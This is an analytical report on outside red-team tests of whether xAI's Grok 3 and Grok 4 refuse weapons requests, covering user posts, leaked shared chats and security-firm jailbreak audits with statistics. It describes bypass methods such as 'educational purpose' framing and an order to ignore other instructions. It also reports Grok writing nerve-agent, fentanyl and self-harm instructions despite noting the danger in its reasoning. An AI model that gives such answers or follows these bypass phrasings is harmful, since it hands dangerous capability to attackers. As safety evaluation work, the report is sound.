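# Independent tests of whether Grok models refuse requests for help with weapons

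## How Grok's safeguards work and what xAI had published when the tests began

Grok is the chat model of xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. In 2025 individual users and security firms reported that Grok 3 and Grok 4 gave instructions for chemical weapons and other hazardous things, often in reply to a plain request. xAI had published no safety test results for either version at the time, so these outside tests were the only public evidence of how Grok handled such requests.

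The reports began with Grok 3 in February 2025. VentureBeat reported that Linus Ekenstam, a software entrepreneur, alleged the model had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for chemical weapons, including lists of suppliers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, logged the story in its incident monitor the same month. Its entry, *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025), is based on press coverage and adds no new test. Similar reports followed the release of Grok 4 in July.

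### From request to answer

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. A refusal is a response that declines to give the harmful content. Grok 4 has several safeguards that act at different points.

xAI's software places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on how to behave and what to decline, before the user's message. A separate classifier, the input filter, also checks the message. According to the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI's report on that model and its safety tests, the company's filters reject certain classes of request, including those about biological and chemical weapons. If the filter flags the message, the exchange ends there, regardless of how the model would have responded.

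If the filter lets the message through, the model writes a response, and whether it refuses depends partly on its training and its system prompt. During training, developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, so that it learns to tell the two apart. xAI found that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt contained a refusal policy, and that the model's reasoning went through the policy explicitly. With training alone, then, Grok 4 failed to refuse some harmful requests that it would have refused with the policy, but xAI gave no figure for the difference.

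The last safeguard would be an output filter, a classifier that checks the finished answer before the user sees it. In a draft risk management framework from February 2025, xAI listed input and output filters among the measures it might use, but its model cards for Grok 4 and the later Grok 4.1 mention only input filters.

A harmful answer reaches the user only if every layer fails. If a filter misses one request in ten, and the model answers one in ten of those that get past it, one request in a hundred succeeds. Multiplying the rates this way probably underestimates the risk when someone is trying to get around the safeguards, because wording that hides a request's purpose from the filter may also hide it from the model. Filters also miss more requests under attack. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which scores the filter separately from the model, the filter missed 3% of direct requests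 for restricted biology and 20% of those that came with text meant to manipulate it.

Outsiders see only the final response, so they often cannot tell which layer produced a refusal. A harmful answer means that every layer failed or that some were missing, and nobody outside xAI could rule out missing layers in Grok 3. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index of what AI developers disclose, gave xAI no credit for disclosing Grok 3's safeguards because the list in the draft framework applied only to future models.

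### The app and the API

People can use the same Grok model through xAI's consumer app or through the API, which connects the model to other software. In the app, xAI writes the system prompt and users cannot replace it. API customers can supply their own system prompt, which gives an attacker a second place to put manipulative text. xAI therefore tested Grok 4 against system prompt attacks only through the API.

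The safeguards may also differ between the app and the API. Requests sent through the API don't necessarily include the instructions a developer writes for its own app, and in its draft framework xAI raised the possibility of different controls for consumers on mobile apps and businesses using the API. The model's measured ability can vary as well. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, xAI scored Grok 4 at 71% in the app and 60% through the API.

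Grok 3 was at first available only in the app and on the social network X. xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), said the API was still weeks away, so the earliest reports almost certainly concern the consumer product. Grok 4 launched in both the consumer product and the API at the same time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Grok 4* that users could neither see the model's reasoning nor switch it off, so testers could not check whether refusing had come up in that reasoning. A firm that sends hundreds of test prompts will normally use the API, while a user posting screenshots has normally used the app, so their results can differ even if neither has made a mistake.

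The date of a test matters as much as the route used to reach the model, because a developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, while retraining is slow. The effect of a new prompt can be large. When Grok posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025, xAI blamed a line in the system prompt that told the model not to be afraid of offending people. xAI publishes its system prompts, but Willison could not find that line in the published history, so the public record was an incomplete guide to the prompts Grok was using.

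The July tests are hard to compare with xAI's own figures for the same reason. In the Grok 4 model card of 20 August, xAI reported on the versions then available to customers, which had a protective system prompt and filters, but it did not say when it had added these safeguards. Testers in July may have faced weaker safeguards than the ones xAI measured, or the same ones.

### Capability, willingness and uplift

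Developers use dangerous capability evaluations to test what a model could contribute to serious harm, including whether it can produce accurate material about weapons. They usually remove the model's safeguards first. xAI did so when it tested Grok 4's knowledge of biology and chemistry, and cautioned that a high score meant greater capability and "not necessarily increased risk".

Willingness is whether the model provides the material when the safeguards are on. The usual measure is the answer rate, which is how often the model answers requests it should refuse. A very capable model may refuse every request, while a weak one may produce a long document full of errors. Someone without training in chemistry will have trouble telling that document from a correct one, so a screenshot of a fluent answer is good evidence of willingness but poor evidence of capability.

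Uplift is how much further a person gets with the model than with ordinary sources such as a web search. An accurate answer may provide very little uplift if the same facts are in a textbook. James Milnes, a former weapons specialist at the UK Ministry of Defence and NATO, told LBC that the main constraints are still intent, access to materials and practical competence, and that AI can speed up learning without replacing real capability. Measuring uplift therefore requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not, which cannot be done from a transcript.

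Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had run dangerous capability evaluations on Grok 4 before releasing it (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI did not publish the results. They would have shown the public what Grok 4 knew, but perhaps not whether it refused to share that knowledge.

Tests of willingness also differ in how hard the tester tries to get round the safeguards. In a direct request, the tester asks plainly for harmful content. A jailbreak is input written to make a model give what its safeguards should block. Testers usually measure jailbreaks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful content. A successful jailbreak shows that a determined person can defeat the safeguards, which is more or less alarming depending on the skill and time it took. An answered direct request is a more basic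 failure because the person asking needed no skill. A single percentage that combines the two is therefore hard to interpret.

What counts as a failure is open to some argument. xAI instructed Grok 4 to decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm, reasoning that a model often cannot distinguish malice from curiosity. In its draft framework, xAI also allowed answers containing information that is already easy to find, for example through an internet search. A tester with a stricter standard could therefore record a failure where Grok had followed company policy. Under that policy, detailed instructions for producing a chemical weapon are much harder to defend than a general explanation of how such weapons work.

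### What xAI had published

The main dates fall within little more than six months of 2025.

| Date | Release or publication | Safety information on the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Draft risk management framework | None; the draft covered only models not yet in development |
| 17 February | Grok 3 | None; xAI published capability benchmarks |
| 9 July | Grok 4, in the app and through the API | None; xAI published capability benchmarks |
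| 20 August | Updated framework and Grok 4 model card | First published refusal and dangerous capability results |

xAI's draft framework, dated 10 February, came out a week before Grok 3 but could not serve as a safety report on that model. It listed possible safeguards and left the choice of thresholds to a later edition (xAI, 2025). The company promised an update within three months, but the revised framework is dated 20 August, six months after the draft (xAI, 2025).

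Grok 3 launched late on Monday 17 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). The written announcement followed two days later and gave scores for mathematics, science and coding, but none for safety. xAI's July announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), also gave capability scores but no safety scores. xAI published the Grok 4 model card six weeks after it released the model.

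xAI appears never to have published a model card for Grok 3. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical review of the August documents, called the Grok 4 card the company's first. When the Stanford researchers assessed Grok 3 for their December index, ten months after its launch, they found no published results from any risk evaluation. The nearest thing to an official account is a remark in the Grok 4 card, where xAI acknowledged that earlier generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". It attached no number to this and did not say which generations it meant.

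xAI has since promised on its *Trust & Safety* web page to publish a detailed card for each of its frontier models, meaning its most capable ones. Its 2026 card for Grok 4.6 includes a section on refusals of weapons requests.

Other leading developers usually published a safety report, which many of them call a system card, alongside a major model. Futurism reported that Boaz Barak, a researcher at xAI's rival OpenAI, named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as companies that did this. There were exceptions. TechCrunch noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had issued no card for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model, and that Google had taken months to publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, Nolan found that most leading developers had released at least some safety information on their most powerful models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI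 and other companies had committed to disclose what their models could do, which uses were inappropriate, and how they had assessed the risks.

xAI meanwhile marketed Grok as unfiltered. Musk repeatedly insisted that it would not be politically correct, according to TechRadar's *xAI debuts powerful Grok 4 AI model*. This was a promise about opinions and tone, and xAI did not extend it to weapons. In the February draft, xAI wrote that it trained Grok to "robustly refuse" requests for help with highly injurious misuse. It published no test result to support that claim until the Grok 4 card in August.

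## Reports from individual users

The earliest outside evidence on Grok 3 came from people who had been using it for a few days. They posted screenshots and links to their conversations on X, and journalists reported on the posts. A pseudonymous user tested Grok 4 more systematically in July 2025. In August, reporters found harmful answers among Grok conversations that had appeared in Google searches.

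### Grok 3 in February 2025

Linus Ekenstam co-founded Flocurve, which makes software for finding sales leads, and VentureBeat noted that he calls himself an "AI evangelist". In late February, he posted on X about the hundreds of pages of instructions and said the compound could kill millions of people. The Daily Dot, a news site about internet culture, reported that on 24 February he also said Grok had given him several plans for assassinating Elon Musk.

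Ekenstam showed the public much less than he described. Werner's jokey blog post, *Elon’s Grok 3 now builds chemical weapons for you…*, describes a redacted screenshot in which Grok listed ingredients and steps for making an unnamed toxin. Ekenstam wrote that he also had a shopping list for the laboratory equipment. He did not name the compound, and the accounts of his posts do not mention him releasing the full text.

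Withholding the material was responsible, because publishing it would have spread any dangerous information it contained. But it also meant that no chemist could check the instructions, so the claim about millions of deaths rests on a software entrepreneur's judgement.

VentureBeat, the Daily Dot and Werner do not report what Ekenstam typed, so it is unclear whether he made a direct request or used a jailbreak. The advice Werner quotes from Grok is about a "bunker lab", which may mean that earlier messages had set up a scenario. That scenario could have been anything from a remark about the user's circumstances to a role-play meant to defeat the safeguards.

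Other people posted similar results in the same few days, and the Daily Dot collected several of them. Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, one X user linked to a long conversation in which Grok discussed making illegal drugs and avoiding detection. The user said the conversation then moved on to nerve gas, and then to a chemical weapon that Grok had invented and named. Such a weapon is especially hard to assess, because there is no known substance to compare it with and it may be fictional. Another user, whom the Daily Dot called a researcher, used an easy jailbreak to get a guide to petrol bombs and a design for a home missile defence system. Others said Grok had given them information about 3D-printed guns.

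These posts lend Ekenstam some support, since several people apparently got weapons-related material from the same product within days of its release, but they did not repeat his test. The topics differed, at least one person used a jailbreak, and a petrol bomb is far less dangerous than a nerve agent. A weapons request at the end of a long conversation is also a different test from one that opens it, because the model's response depends on what came before. Ekenstam said in a video that he and about nine others had been trying to reach xAI, which shows that other people were worried but not how many had obtained the same answers.

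In January, before Grok 3 came out, X users had already pointed out that Grok would explain how to make explosives at home and link to the necessary items on Amazon.

As the story spread, some coverage dropped the qualifications from Ekenstam's claim. VentureBeat had written that he "alleged" it. The OECD monitor lists four French-language articles on Grok 3 and chemical weapons from between 28 February and 4 March, and one of the headlines states as fact that the model provides hundreds of pages of instructions. The monitor's AI-generated summary says that Grok 3 "alarmed testers", in the plural. Much of this coverage appears to go back to one man's posts, so the number of articles is little evidence that the claim was well supported.

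xAI's reported response is better corroboration. Ekenstam later wrote that the company had been "very responsive" and had added safeguards that made the information much harder to get. If that is right, xAI presumably believed his transcripts were genuine.

### Grok 4 in July 2025

On 10 and 11 July, within two days of Grok 4's release, a pseudonymous user who works as a safety tester sent the model a series of hazardous requests and published an account of the results. The tester reported using no role-play, social engineering or gradual build-up over a conversation. The account included the wording of some requests and extracts from the answers, but left out the full instructions.

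| Subject of the request | What the tester reported |
|---|---|
| A nerve agent | Several pages of production instructions |
| A second nerve agent | Comprehensive production instructions |
| Fentanyl | Full production instructions |
| Extremist propaganda | A long Arabic text calling for mass violence |
| A nuclear weapon | A guide that the tester thought was of little practical use |
| Plague bacteria | Help with growing them |
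| Self-harm | Step-by-step instructions |

This was a much better test than Ekenstam's. It covered several kinds of harm and had a date and a named model. The tester also published some of the wording, so another person could have tried the same thing. The tester mentioned a price of $30, which suggests they used the consumer subscription rather than the API.

The seven results vary in seriousness, and a transcript is better evidence for some than for others. Instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous only if they are correct and the reader can carry them out. Propaganda is harmful as soon as someone circulates it, accurate or not, so anyone who reads Arabic can tell from the text whether the model failed. Self-harm instructions are similar in that they require little skill or equipment. The tester considered these the most immediate danger, and the nuclear guide probably the least, because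 the public cannot get weapons-grade plutonium.

Grok 4's full reasoning was hidden, as Willison had noted, but the tester could see summaries of it. The summary for the first nerve agent described the request as dangerous and illegal, yet the model then researched the subject and answered. Grok likewise noted the danger and legal restrictions of the nuclear request before providing the guide.

The tester concluded that Grok 4 could recognise harmful requests but failed to refuse them. That conclusion is reasonable for those two requests. It also fits xAI's later finding that Grok 4 refused much more often when its system prompt contained a refusal policy, since a model can recognise that a request is dangerous without having a firm instruction to decline it. However, a summary is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer. In the plague test, the summary described a search on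 X for xAI's announcements and had almost nothing to do with the request, so the summaries may be unreliable even when they make sense.

The tester did not try malicious code, child safety or advanced biological weapons, so the account's claim that nothing would reasonably stop Grok 4 from helping a skilled user develop such weapons was a guess. Growing plague bacteria is a common test case for biological threats, but it is far from advanced weapons work, and a model might answer one request and refuse the other.

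The user also inferred that xAI had done little meaningful red-teaming before release. The results give some reason to suspect this but cannot prove it, because a company can find a problem in testing and still release the model.

### Whether the requests were direct

The tester insisted that this was not a jailbreak because Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards to break. If so, the results would be more serious than a successful jailbreak. But the tester said in several of the requests that the material was for educational purposes, and also admitted asking the model to ignore extraneous instructions, so the requests were probably not all direct.

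The tester rightly called the caveats about educational purpose weak. Such a purpose arguably does nothing to make the request acceptable, because a student has no more need than anyone else for a complete production method for a nerve agent. Adding the caveat also takes no skill, and a curious or malicious person might well do so without ever having heard of jailbreaks.

xAI instructs Grok to decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm. The stated purpose is weak evidence that the intent is innocent, so a model that answers a request that includes it might have refused the same request without it.

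The instruction to ignore other instructions is harder to excuse, because it adds nothing to the request and its obvious use is to weaken any refusal instructions in the system prompt. That makes it a jailbreak under the usual definition, though an extremely crude one. It is unclear from the account which of the seven requests included it.

The self-harm request did not mention suicide, and Grok did not interpret it as being about suicide. An indirect request like this tests whether a model notices that a person may be in danger. That is important, but a model that fails to notice would not necessarily answer a plain question about suicide methods. The tester later explained that other wordings led to similar answers, and that they had written this one to be short and to work as an opening message.

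The published account does not compare Grok 4's responses to the same requests with and without the stated purpose. Sending each version several times, in fresh conversations, would have mostly settled whether the purpose made a difference. If Grok 4 had answered both versions equally often, the requests could be treated as direct.

The tester's requests are best described as very lightly disguised. They show that getting hazardous answers from Grok 4 on those two days took almost no skill. It would not be surprising if Grok 4 also answered the same requests without any excuse, but the tests do not quite show that it did.

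### Shared conversations in Google's search results

Grok's share button created a web page of a conversation that a user could send to somebody else. xAI left these pages open to search engines without warning users. *Elon Musk's xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* (Martin, 2025) described the problem in Forbes on 20 August, when Google had indexed more than 370,000 of the pages by its own estimate.

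Many of the conversations were about routine work, such as writing social media posts. Martin also found instructions for making fentanyl and methamphetamine, building a bomb and writing malware, as well as methods of suicide and a detailed plan for assassinating Musk. xAI did not respond to his request for comment.

Some later coverage, including eWeek's *Grok AI’s Share Feature Exposed Thousands of User Chats on Google* (2025), repeated Forbes's reporting. Fortune examined some of the transcripts itself. Its article, *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025), described one that explained how to make a Class A drug, the most strictly controlled category in British law, and another that gave detailed instructions for assassinating Musk. The second may have been the conversation Martin had already found.

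The shared conversations are more clearly authentic than any other evidence from individual users. They were on Grok's own website, where reporters from two publications could open them, so there is little reason to doubt that Grok gave these answers. By contrast, anyone can edit a screenshot, and redactions make a forgery harder to spot.

The transcripts confirm that Grok helped with drugs and a bomb, but they give less support to the claims about weapons of mass destruction. Martin quoted xAI's ban on using Grok to develop chemical and biological weapons, but neither he nor Nolan listed instructions for such a weapon among the examples. On nerve agents, the evidence from individuals still consists of Ekenstam's screenshot, the X user's conversation and the July test.

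The identity of the users is also uncertain. Martin thought that security engineers, red-teamers or people who work on user safety had probably started some of the conversations about drugs and bombs. Some of the transcripts may also overlap with the February posts. Ekenstam had asked Grok for plans to assassinate Musk, and another user had posted a link to a conversation about drugs and nerve gas. Anyone who used the share button to warn others about a harmful answer would have created the kind of page that Google indexed. Nobody has shown that the reporters found the same conversations, but the transcripts cannot be counted as wholly independent of the earlier posts.

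Some of the people in the archive were ordinary users. Martin spoke to Andrew Clifford, a British journalist who had used Grok to summarise newspaper front pages, and to Nathan Lambert, a scientist at the Allen Institute for AI who had used it to summarise his blog posts. Neither had known that the pages were public. Their conversations were harmless, and the users who had the hazardous ones remain unidentified. Given the number of conversations in the archive, people with no professional interest in safety probably also received hazardous answers, but the reporting does not prove it.

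The version of Grok that gave the harmful answers is also unknown. The two articles do not include dates for the answers, and Martin could not establish when xAI had introduced the share button. X users had been warning since January, before the release of Grok 3, that Google was indexing Grok conversations. The answers could therefore have come from Grok 3, Grok 4 or an older model.

Calculating how often Grok answered harmful requests would require the number of such requests in the archive, including those it refused. Dividing the number of harmful answers by the total of 370,000 would give a nearly meaningless rate. Neither Martin nor Nolan gave the number of harmful requests or said how many transcripts they had read. Even a complete count would be biased, because users are more likely to share a shocking answer than a polite refusal.

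Conversations with other chatbots were exposed too. Nolan reported that Google had indexed more than 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, and Fortune (2026) later put the number at almost 100,000. Conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude appeared in Google's results in 2025 and again in July 2026. These privacy failures do not show how often each model refuses. A fair comparison would require searching the archived conversations of all three chatbots for harmful requests and counting the refusals in each.

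### Failed attempts and repeat tests

A single genuine transcript of Grok giving instructions for a nerve agent can be enough to show that its safeguards failed on that occasion, however many other requests it refused. The July account is useful as such evidence because it identifies the model and the dates. Ekenstam's posts do the same for Grok 3, with less detail.

How often the safeguards failed is a different matter, because people seldom post their unsuccessful attempts. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one minute and an answer the next. Suppose a model answers a fraction p of harmful requests, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of getting at least one answer in n attempts is then

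1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model answers 5% of harmful requests, a person who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. That person can then post a real screenshot of the answer, even though the model refuses 95% of such requests. The same applies when 20 people try once each and only those who get an answer post about it.

Grok appeared to do much worse in the July test, answering all seven reported requests, but the tester did not say how many attempts were made, and the later remark about other wordings implies that there were more than seven. If those seven were the only attempts, a low answer rate would be hard to believe, since even a model that answered 65% of such requests would answer seven in a row only about 5% of the time. That calculation also assumes that every request was equally likely to succeed, which is unlikely for subjects as different as propaganda and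 plague.

In 2026, a public tester posted screenshots of an apparent failure in Grok 4.5. The security company Penligent pointed out that the screenshots did not show the number of attempts, the prompts that had failed, the exact model version or the system instructions. It also asked whether the result would recur in a clean session. Most of these objections also apply to the posts of February 2025, and some apply to the July test.

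None of the individual users published results from another model on the same requests. The July tester argued that every major AI system has jailbreaks and that Grok 4 was different because it did not need one. This may be correct, but it relies on the tester's general impression of other models. The nearest thing to a comparison was accidental. The forum where the tester posted the account used an OpenAI model to check new posts for spam, and OpenAI's API rejected the post as a possible breach of its usage policy. OpenAI's filter was evidently sensitive to the subject, but it was arguably too strict in blocking a warning about weapons instructions, and the rejection does not show how OpenAI's model would have responded to the original requests.

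No one published a check of whether the answers were accurate. The July tester was not interested in the contents of the instructions, and neither Martin nor Nolan reported asking a specialist to assess the transcripts. A chemist could in principle have examined them privately, as weapons specialists do in some formal evaluations.

The lack of independent repetition would have been the easiest of these gaps to fill, at least for the July requests with published wording, but someone would have had to repeat them quickly. By 15 July the tester had noticed new filters on some chemical, biological and self-harm requests, although these did not stop the methods in the original account. A refusal after that could have come from the new filters, so it would not have shown that the first results were wrong. Nobody could repeat Ekenstam's test, even in February, without knowing what he had typed.

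## Audits by security firms

Several security firms tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 in the weeks after each release. These firms do red-teaming, which means they try to make a system fail, as an adversary would. Unlike the individual users, most of them reported how many prompts they sent, and they usually tested other companies' models as well. However, they mostly used jailbreaks, and only some of their prompts were about weapons.

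### Grok 3

Adversa AI published its test results for Grok 3 on 18 February 2025, the day after the model launched. The firm had earlier tested a previous version of Grok and six other chatbots, and Grok did worst, according to VentureBeat's *With little urging Grok will detail how to make bombs concoct drugs*. Adversa AI repeated what it called a very simple experiment on Grok 3, using known types of jailbreak to ask how to make a bomb, extract an illegal drug and get rid of a body. Its *Grok 3 Jailbreak and AI Red Teaming* claims that every type of jailbreak worked for all three topics.

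Tangermann's *Researchers Find Elon Musk's New Grok AI Is Extremely Vulnerable to Hacking* gave a slightly different count: three of Adversa's four techniques had worked on Grok 3, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic had resisted all four. Adversa's post covers only three types of jailbreak, so it may have left out a fourth that failed. Either way, the sample was tiny. Adversa illustrated the results with screenshots, did not say how many attempts it had made, and cautioned that the test was "not an exhaustive ranking".

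Holistic AI, a London firm, ran a larger test a week later. Its *Grok-3 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit* used 37 jailbreak prompts in the consumer product's "Think" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. An AI model graded each response as safe or unsafe, and a person checked the grade. Grok 3 blocked one of the 37 prompts.

Other models did much better on the same prompts. DeepSeek's R1 had blocked 12 and OpenAI's o1 had blocked all 37, according to Holistic AI's *DeepSeek R1 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit*. The firm's *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library* later added Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which blocked all 37, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which blocked 36.

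The prompts were based on known attacks, some of them famous, so xAI could have tried many of them before release. This makes Grok 3's score look worse, but it also makes a perfect score less impressive, because developers can patch a model against particular prompts they know about. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public set of tests for jailbreaks, reports that one type of attack succeeded only about 5% of the time on OpenAI's models after the paper's prompts were released, probably because OpenAI had patched its models against them. OpenAI's o1 may likewise have blocked 37 familiar prompts and still been vulnerable to new ones.

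It is also unclear how harmful Grok's 36 unsafe responses were. In some well-known jailbreaks, the user asks the model to abandon its rules before asking for anything dangerous, and a grader could reasonably mark the model's agreement as unsafe. Holistic AI wrote that R1, once jailbroken, answered any later question, which suggests that the harmful request sometimes came afterwards. Unsafe responses in the wider audit included biased hiring recommendations and risky investment advice without a disclaimer (Lazzaro, 2025, *Anthropic’s Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet*).

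The other models also received 200 prompts that were not jailbreaks, half of them harmful and half harmless. Lazzaro reported that Holistic AI did not run these on Grok 3 because, without an API, it could send only a small number of prompts. This is a serious gap, because Grok 3's result on the jailbreaks is a poor guide to how often it would have answered a direct request. R1 gave 27 unsafe responses, 25 to jailbreaks and two to the other 200 prompts. OpenAI's o1 gave five, all to those 200 prompts. The difference between two and five could easily be chance, but there is no sign that o1's much stronger resistance to jailbreaks made it safer on the other prompts.

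### How precise is one in 37?

Grok 3 blocked 2.7% of the jailbreaks, but with so few prompts the underlying rate could be noticeably higher or lower. If the attempts are independent, a 95% confidence interval gives a range of rates reasonably compatible with the result.

The lower limit is the value of p at which Grok would have only a 2.5% chance of blocking one or more of the 37:

1 − (1 − p)³⁷ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.07%

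The upper limit is the value at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of blocking one or none:

(1 − p)³⁷ + 37p(1 − p)³⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 14%

The exact interval is therefore about 0.07% to 14%. The same calculation for R1's 12 blocked prompts gives 18% to 50%. The ranges do not overlap, so Grok 3's worse score is unlikely to be due to chance.

The interval measures only sampling error, the uncertainty from testing 37 attempts rather than thousands. Holistic AI chose its prompts from its own collection and from published research, not at random from everything that attackers send to Grok, so the true rate for real attacks could lie well outside the interval.

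The attempts were probably not independent either, because many jailbreaks are variants of one another. If the 37 prompts used only ten distinct techniques, and Grok 3 failed to stop any of them, the upper limit would be 31%. That would still be poor, but more than twice the limit calculated from 37 independent attempts.

Grading errors add further uncertainty. Chao and colleagues compared six automated graders with the majority view of three human experts, and found that the graders wrongly flagged between 9% and 64% of the acceptable responses. Errors at the lower end of that range would hardly change a result as high as 36 out of 37, especially as a person had checked the grades, but they matter much more when a model gives few unsafe responses.

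### Holistic AI's test of Grok 4

Holistic AI tested Grok 4 in July 2025, this time through the API. It used three sets of 100 prompts, and people graded all the responses. Holistic AI published the results in *Proactive AI Governance Could've Helped the Grok 4 Launch*.

| Set of 100 prompts | Examples of subjects | Unsafe responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Not given | 90% | 82–95% |
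| Standard harmful requests | Misinformation, bias | 11% | 6–19% |
| Overtly harmful requests | Hate speech, violence, fraud | 15% | 9–24% |

The intervals use the same method as those for Grok 3 and have the same limitations. The intervals for the two sets of plain requests overlap heavily, so there is little evidence that Grok 4 was more likely to answer the worse requests. The gap between these sets and the jailbreaks is far too large to be due to chance.

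Grok 4 refused or safely handled most of the plain requests, so it evidently had some safeguards, but the jailbreaks nearly always bypassed them. This is hard to reconcile with the July tester's view that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards, although that tester asked about different subjects and probably used the consumer app.

The 15% figure may be more worrying than the 90%, because it concerns direct requests. Someone who sent ten overtly malicious requests could expect one or two harmful answers. The 15% figure is also the most sensitive to grading errors. If a grader wrongly flagged 10% of safe responses, a perfect model would appear unsafe 10% of the time, which is nearly the rate Holistic AI reported for standard requests.

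Automated graders do make this kind of mistake. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test developed by an industry consortium, found that AI graders tended to classify safe responses as unsafe. Using human graders was therefore sensible, although Holistic AI did not say how many people graded each response or how often they agreed.

The results cannot show whether Grok 4 was safer than Grok 3. The unsafe rate on jailbreaks fell from 97% to 90%, but Holistic AI had changed the set of prompts and moved from the app to the API. The firm had more than 300,000 adversarial prompts in its library, according to SiliconANGLE's *Holistic AI report* (2025), and choosing a different 100 could easily have changed the rate by 7 percentage points.

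Holistic AI wrote that Grok 4 performed significantly worse than leading models on the same tests. It described its findings as a "moment-in-time snapshot" that later updates by xAI might change.

### SplxAI and the system prompt

SplxAI published its audit, *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?*, on 14 July 2025, five days after Grok 4's release. The firm ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios with no system prompt, with a basic one and with a "hardened" one that its own software had rewritten. It scored the model on security (attempts to extract restricted data or make the model obey hostile instructions), safety (harmful content) and business alignment (whether a chatbot kept to its job).

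| Model and system prompt | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 33.78% | 18.04% | 0.00% |
| Grok 4, none | 0.30% | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| Grok 4, basic | 90.74% | 98.81% | 86.18% |
| Grok 4, hardened | 93.60% | 100.00% | 98.20% |

Without a system prompt, Grok 4 scored 0.42% on SplxAI's safety tests, failing almost all of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o also failed most of them, but its score was about 40 times higher. SplxAI must have run this part of its testing through the API, and it compared the setup to hobbyists' scripts and badly configured developer accounts, so few ordinary users probably encountered Grok 4 in this setup.

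The basic prompt raised Grok 4's safety score to 98.81%. SplxAI had written that prompt for a finance chatbot, so part of the gain may come from Grok refusing any off-topic question, whether it is about explosives or gardening.

Grok 4's business alignment score of 86.18% with the basic prompt makes this more plausible. In a later test, the firm listed refusing tasks outside a chatbot's field as part of that category. If the July category was similar, Grok was probably turning down many harmless requests too.

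SplxAI could have checked by sending the finance chatbot ordinary questions about other subjects and counting the refusals. Chao and colleagues designed JailbreakBench for a similar comparison, pairing each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. Maple and colleagues argue that safety scores need to be read alongside capability scores, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

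Off-topic refusals probably do not explain the whole gain, given xAI's own finding about refusal policies in the system prompt. SplxAI's results for other models also suggest that general safety instructions can help. In August the firm, now called SPLX, tested GPT-5 with what it described as a minimal, generic safety prompt. *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) reports that GPT-5's safety score rose from 13.57% to 57.15% with this prompt, and that GPT-4o's rose from 20.06% to 94.54% with a basic prompt.

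The August results also cast doubt on how stable the scores are. GPT-4o's safety score without a system prompt was close to its July figure, but its security score rose from 33.78% to 81.95%. SPLX did not explain the change. It may have altered the attacks or the scoring, OpenAI may have updated the model, or one of the figures may be wrong. The safety scores seem steadier, but there are only two runs to compare.

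The hardened prompt's perfect safety score is the least informative result in the table. SplxAI's software rewrites the prompt in response to successful attacks and retests it until the model resists them. The firm then reported how well the model did against those same attacks, whereas a fair test would use new ones.

### How many prompts were about weapons

Adversa AI, Holistic AI and SplxAI did not say how many of their prompts concerned weapons, so their headline figures are difficult to use as evidence about chemical or biological weapons in particular.

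Adversa asked about a bomb, but its published examples do not include a chemical or biological weapon. Holistic AI did not list the subjects of the 37 jailbreaks it used on Grok 3. Its full audit used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, but Grok 3 never received them. Chao and colleagues divided the JailbreakBench requests equally among ten categories, including physical harm, fraud, privacy and expert advice, but no category is specifically about weapons.

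Holistic AI's examples for Grok 4 do not mention weapons either, although "violence" could include them. Grok 4 gave unsafe responses to 15 of the 100 overtly harmful requests. If five of those 100 requests were about weapons, Grok 4 could have answered all five or none, so the overall rate of 15% does not show how often it answered requests about weapons.

SplxAI's safety score is similarly broad. In April 2026, the *Safety* page of the company's documentation listed eight tests, including ones for bias, profanity, fake news and privacy. Only one, "Illegal Activities", covered weapons, along with drugs, theft and fraud.

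Even so, if SplxAI used the same eight tests in July 2025 and weighted them equally, Grok 4's average score of 0.42% without a system prompt means it passed at most about 3.4% of the illegal activities test. With the basic prompt, its overall failure rate was only 1.19%, but on the same assumptions it could still have failed nearly 10% of the illegal activities test if it passed everything else.

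Promptfoo, another security company, tested weapons separately. Its *Grok 4 Security Report* (2025) covers more than 1,600 attempts in 39 tests, with an average pass rate of 28.2%. One test concerned weapons of mass destruction, one weapons in general, and one improvised explosives. None of the three was among Grok 4's five worst or five best results, so its pass rate on each was between 13% and 44%.

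That is more relevant to weapons than any of the other firms' overall scores, but some figures in Promptfoo's report do not match. The report gives Grok 4 a pass rate of 50% for security and access control in one place and 77% in another, and the rates for the other broad groups of tests also differ. Promptfoo may have calculated the two sets of rates differently, but it does not explain the discrepancy.

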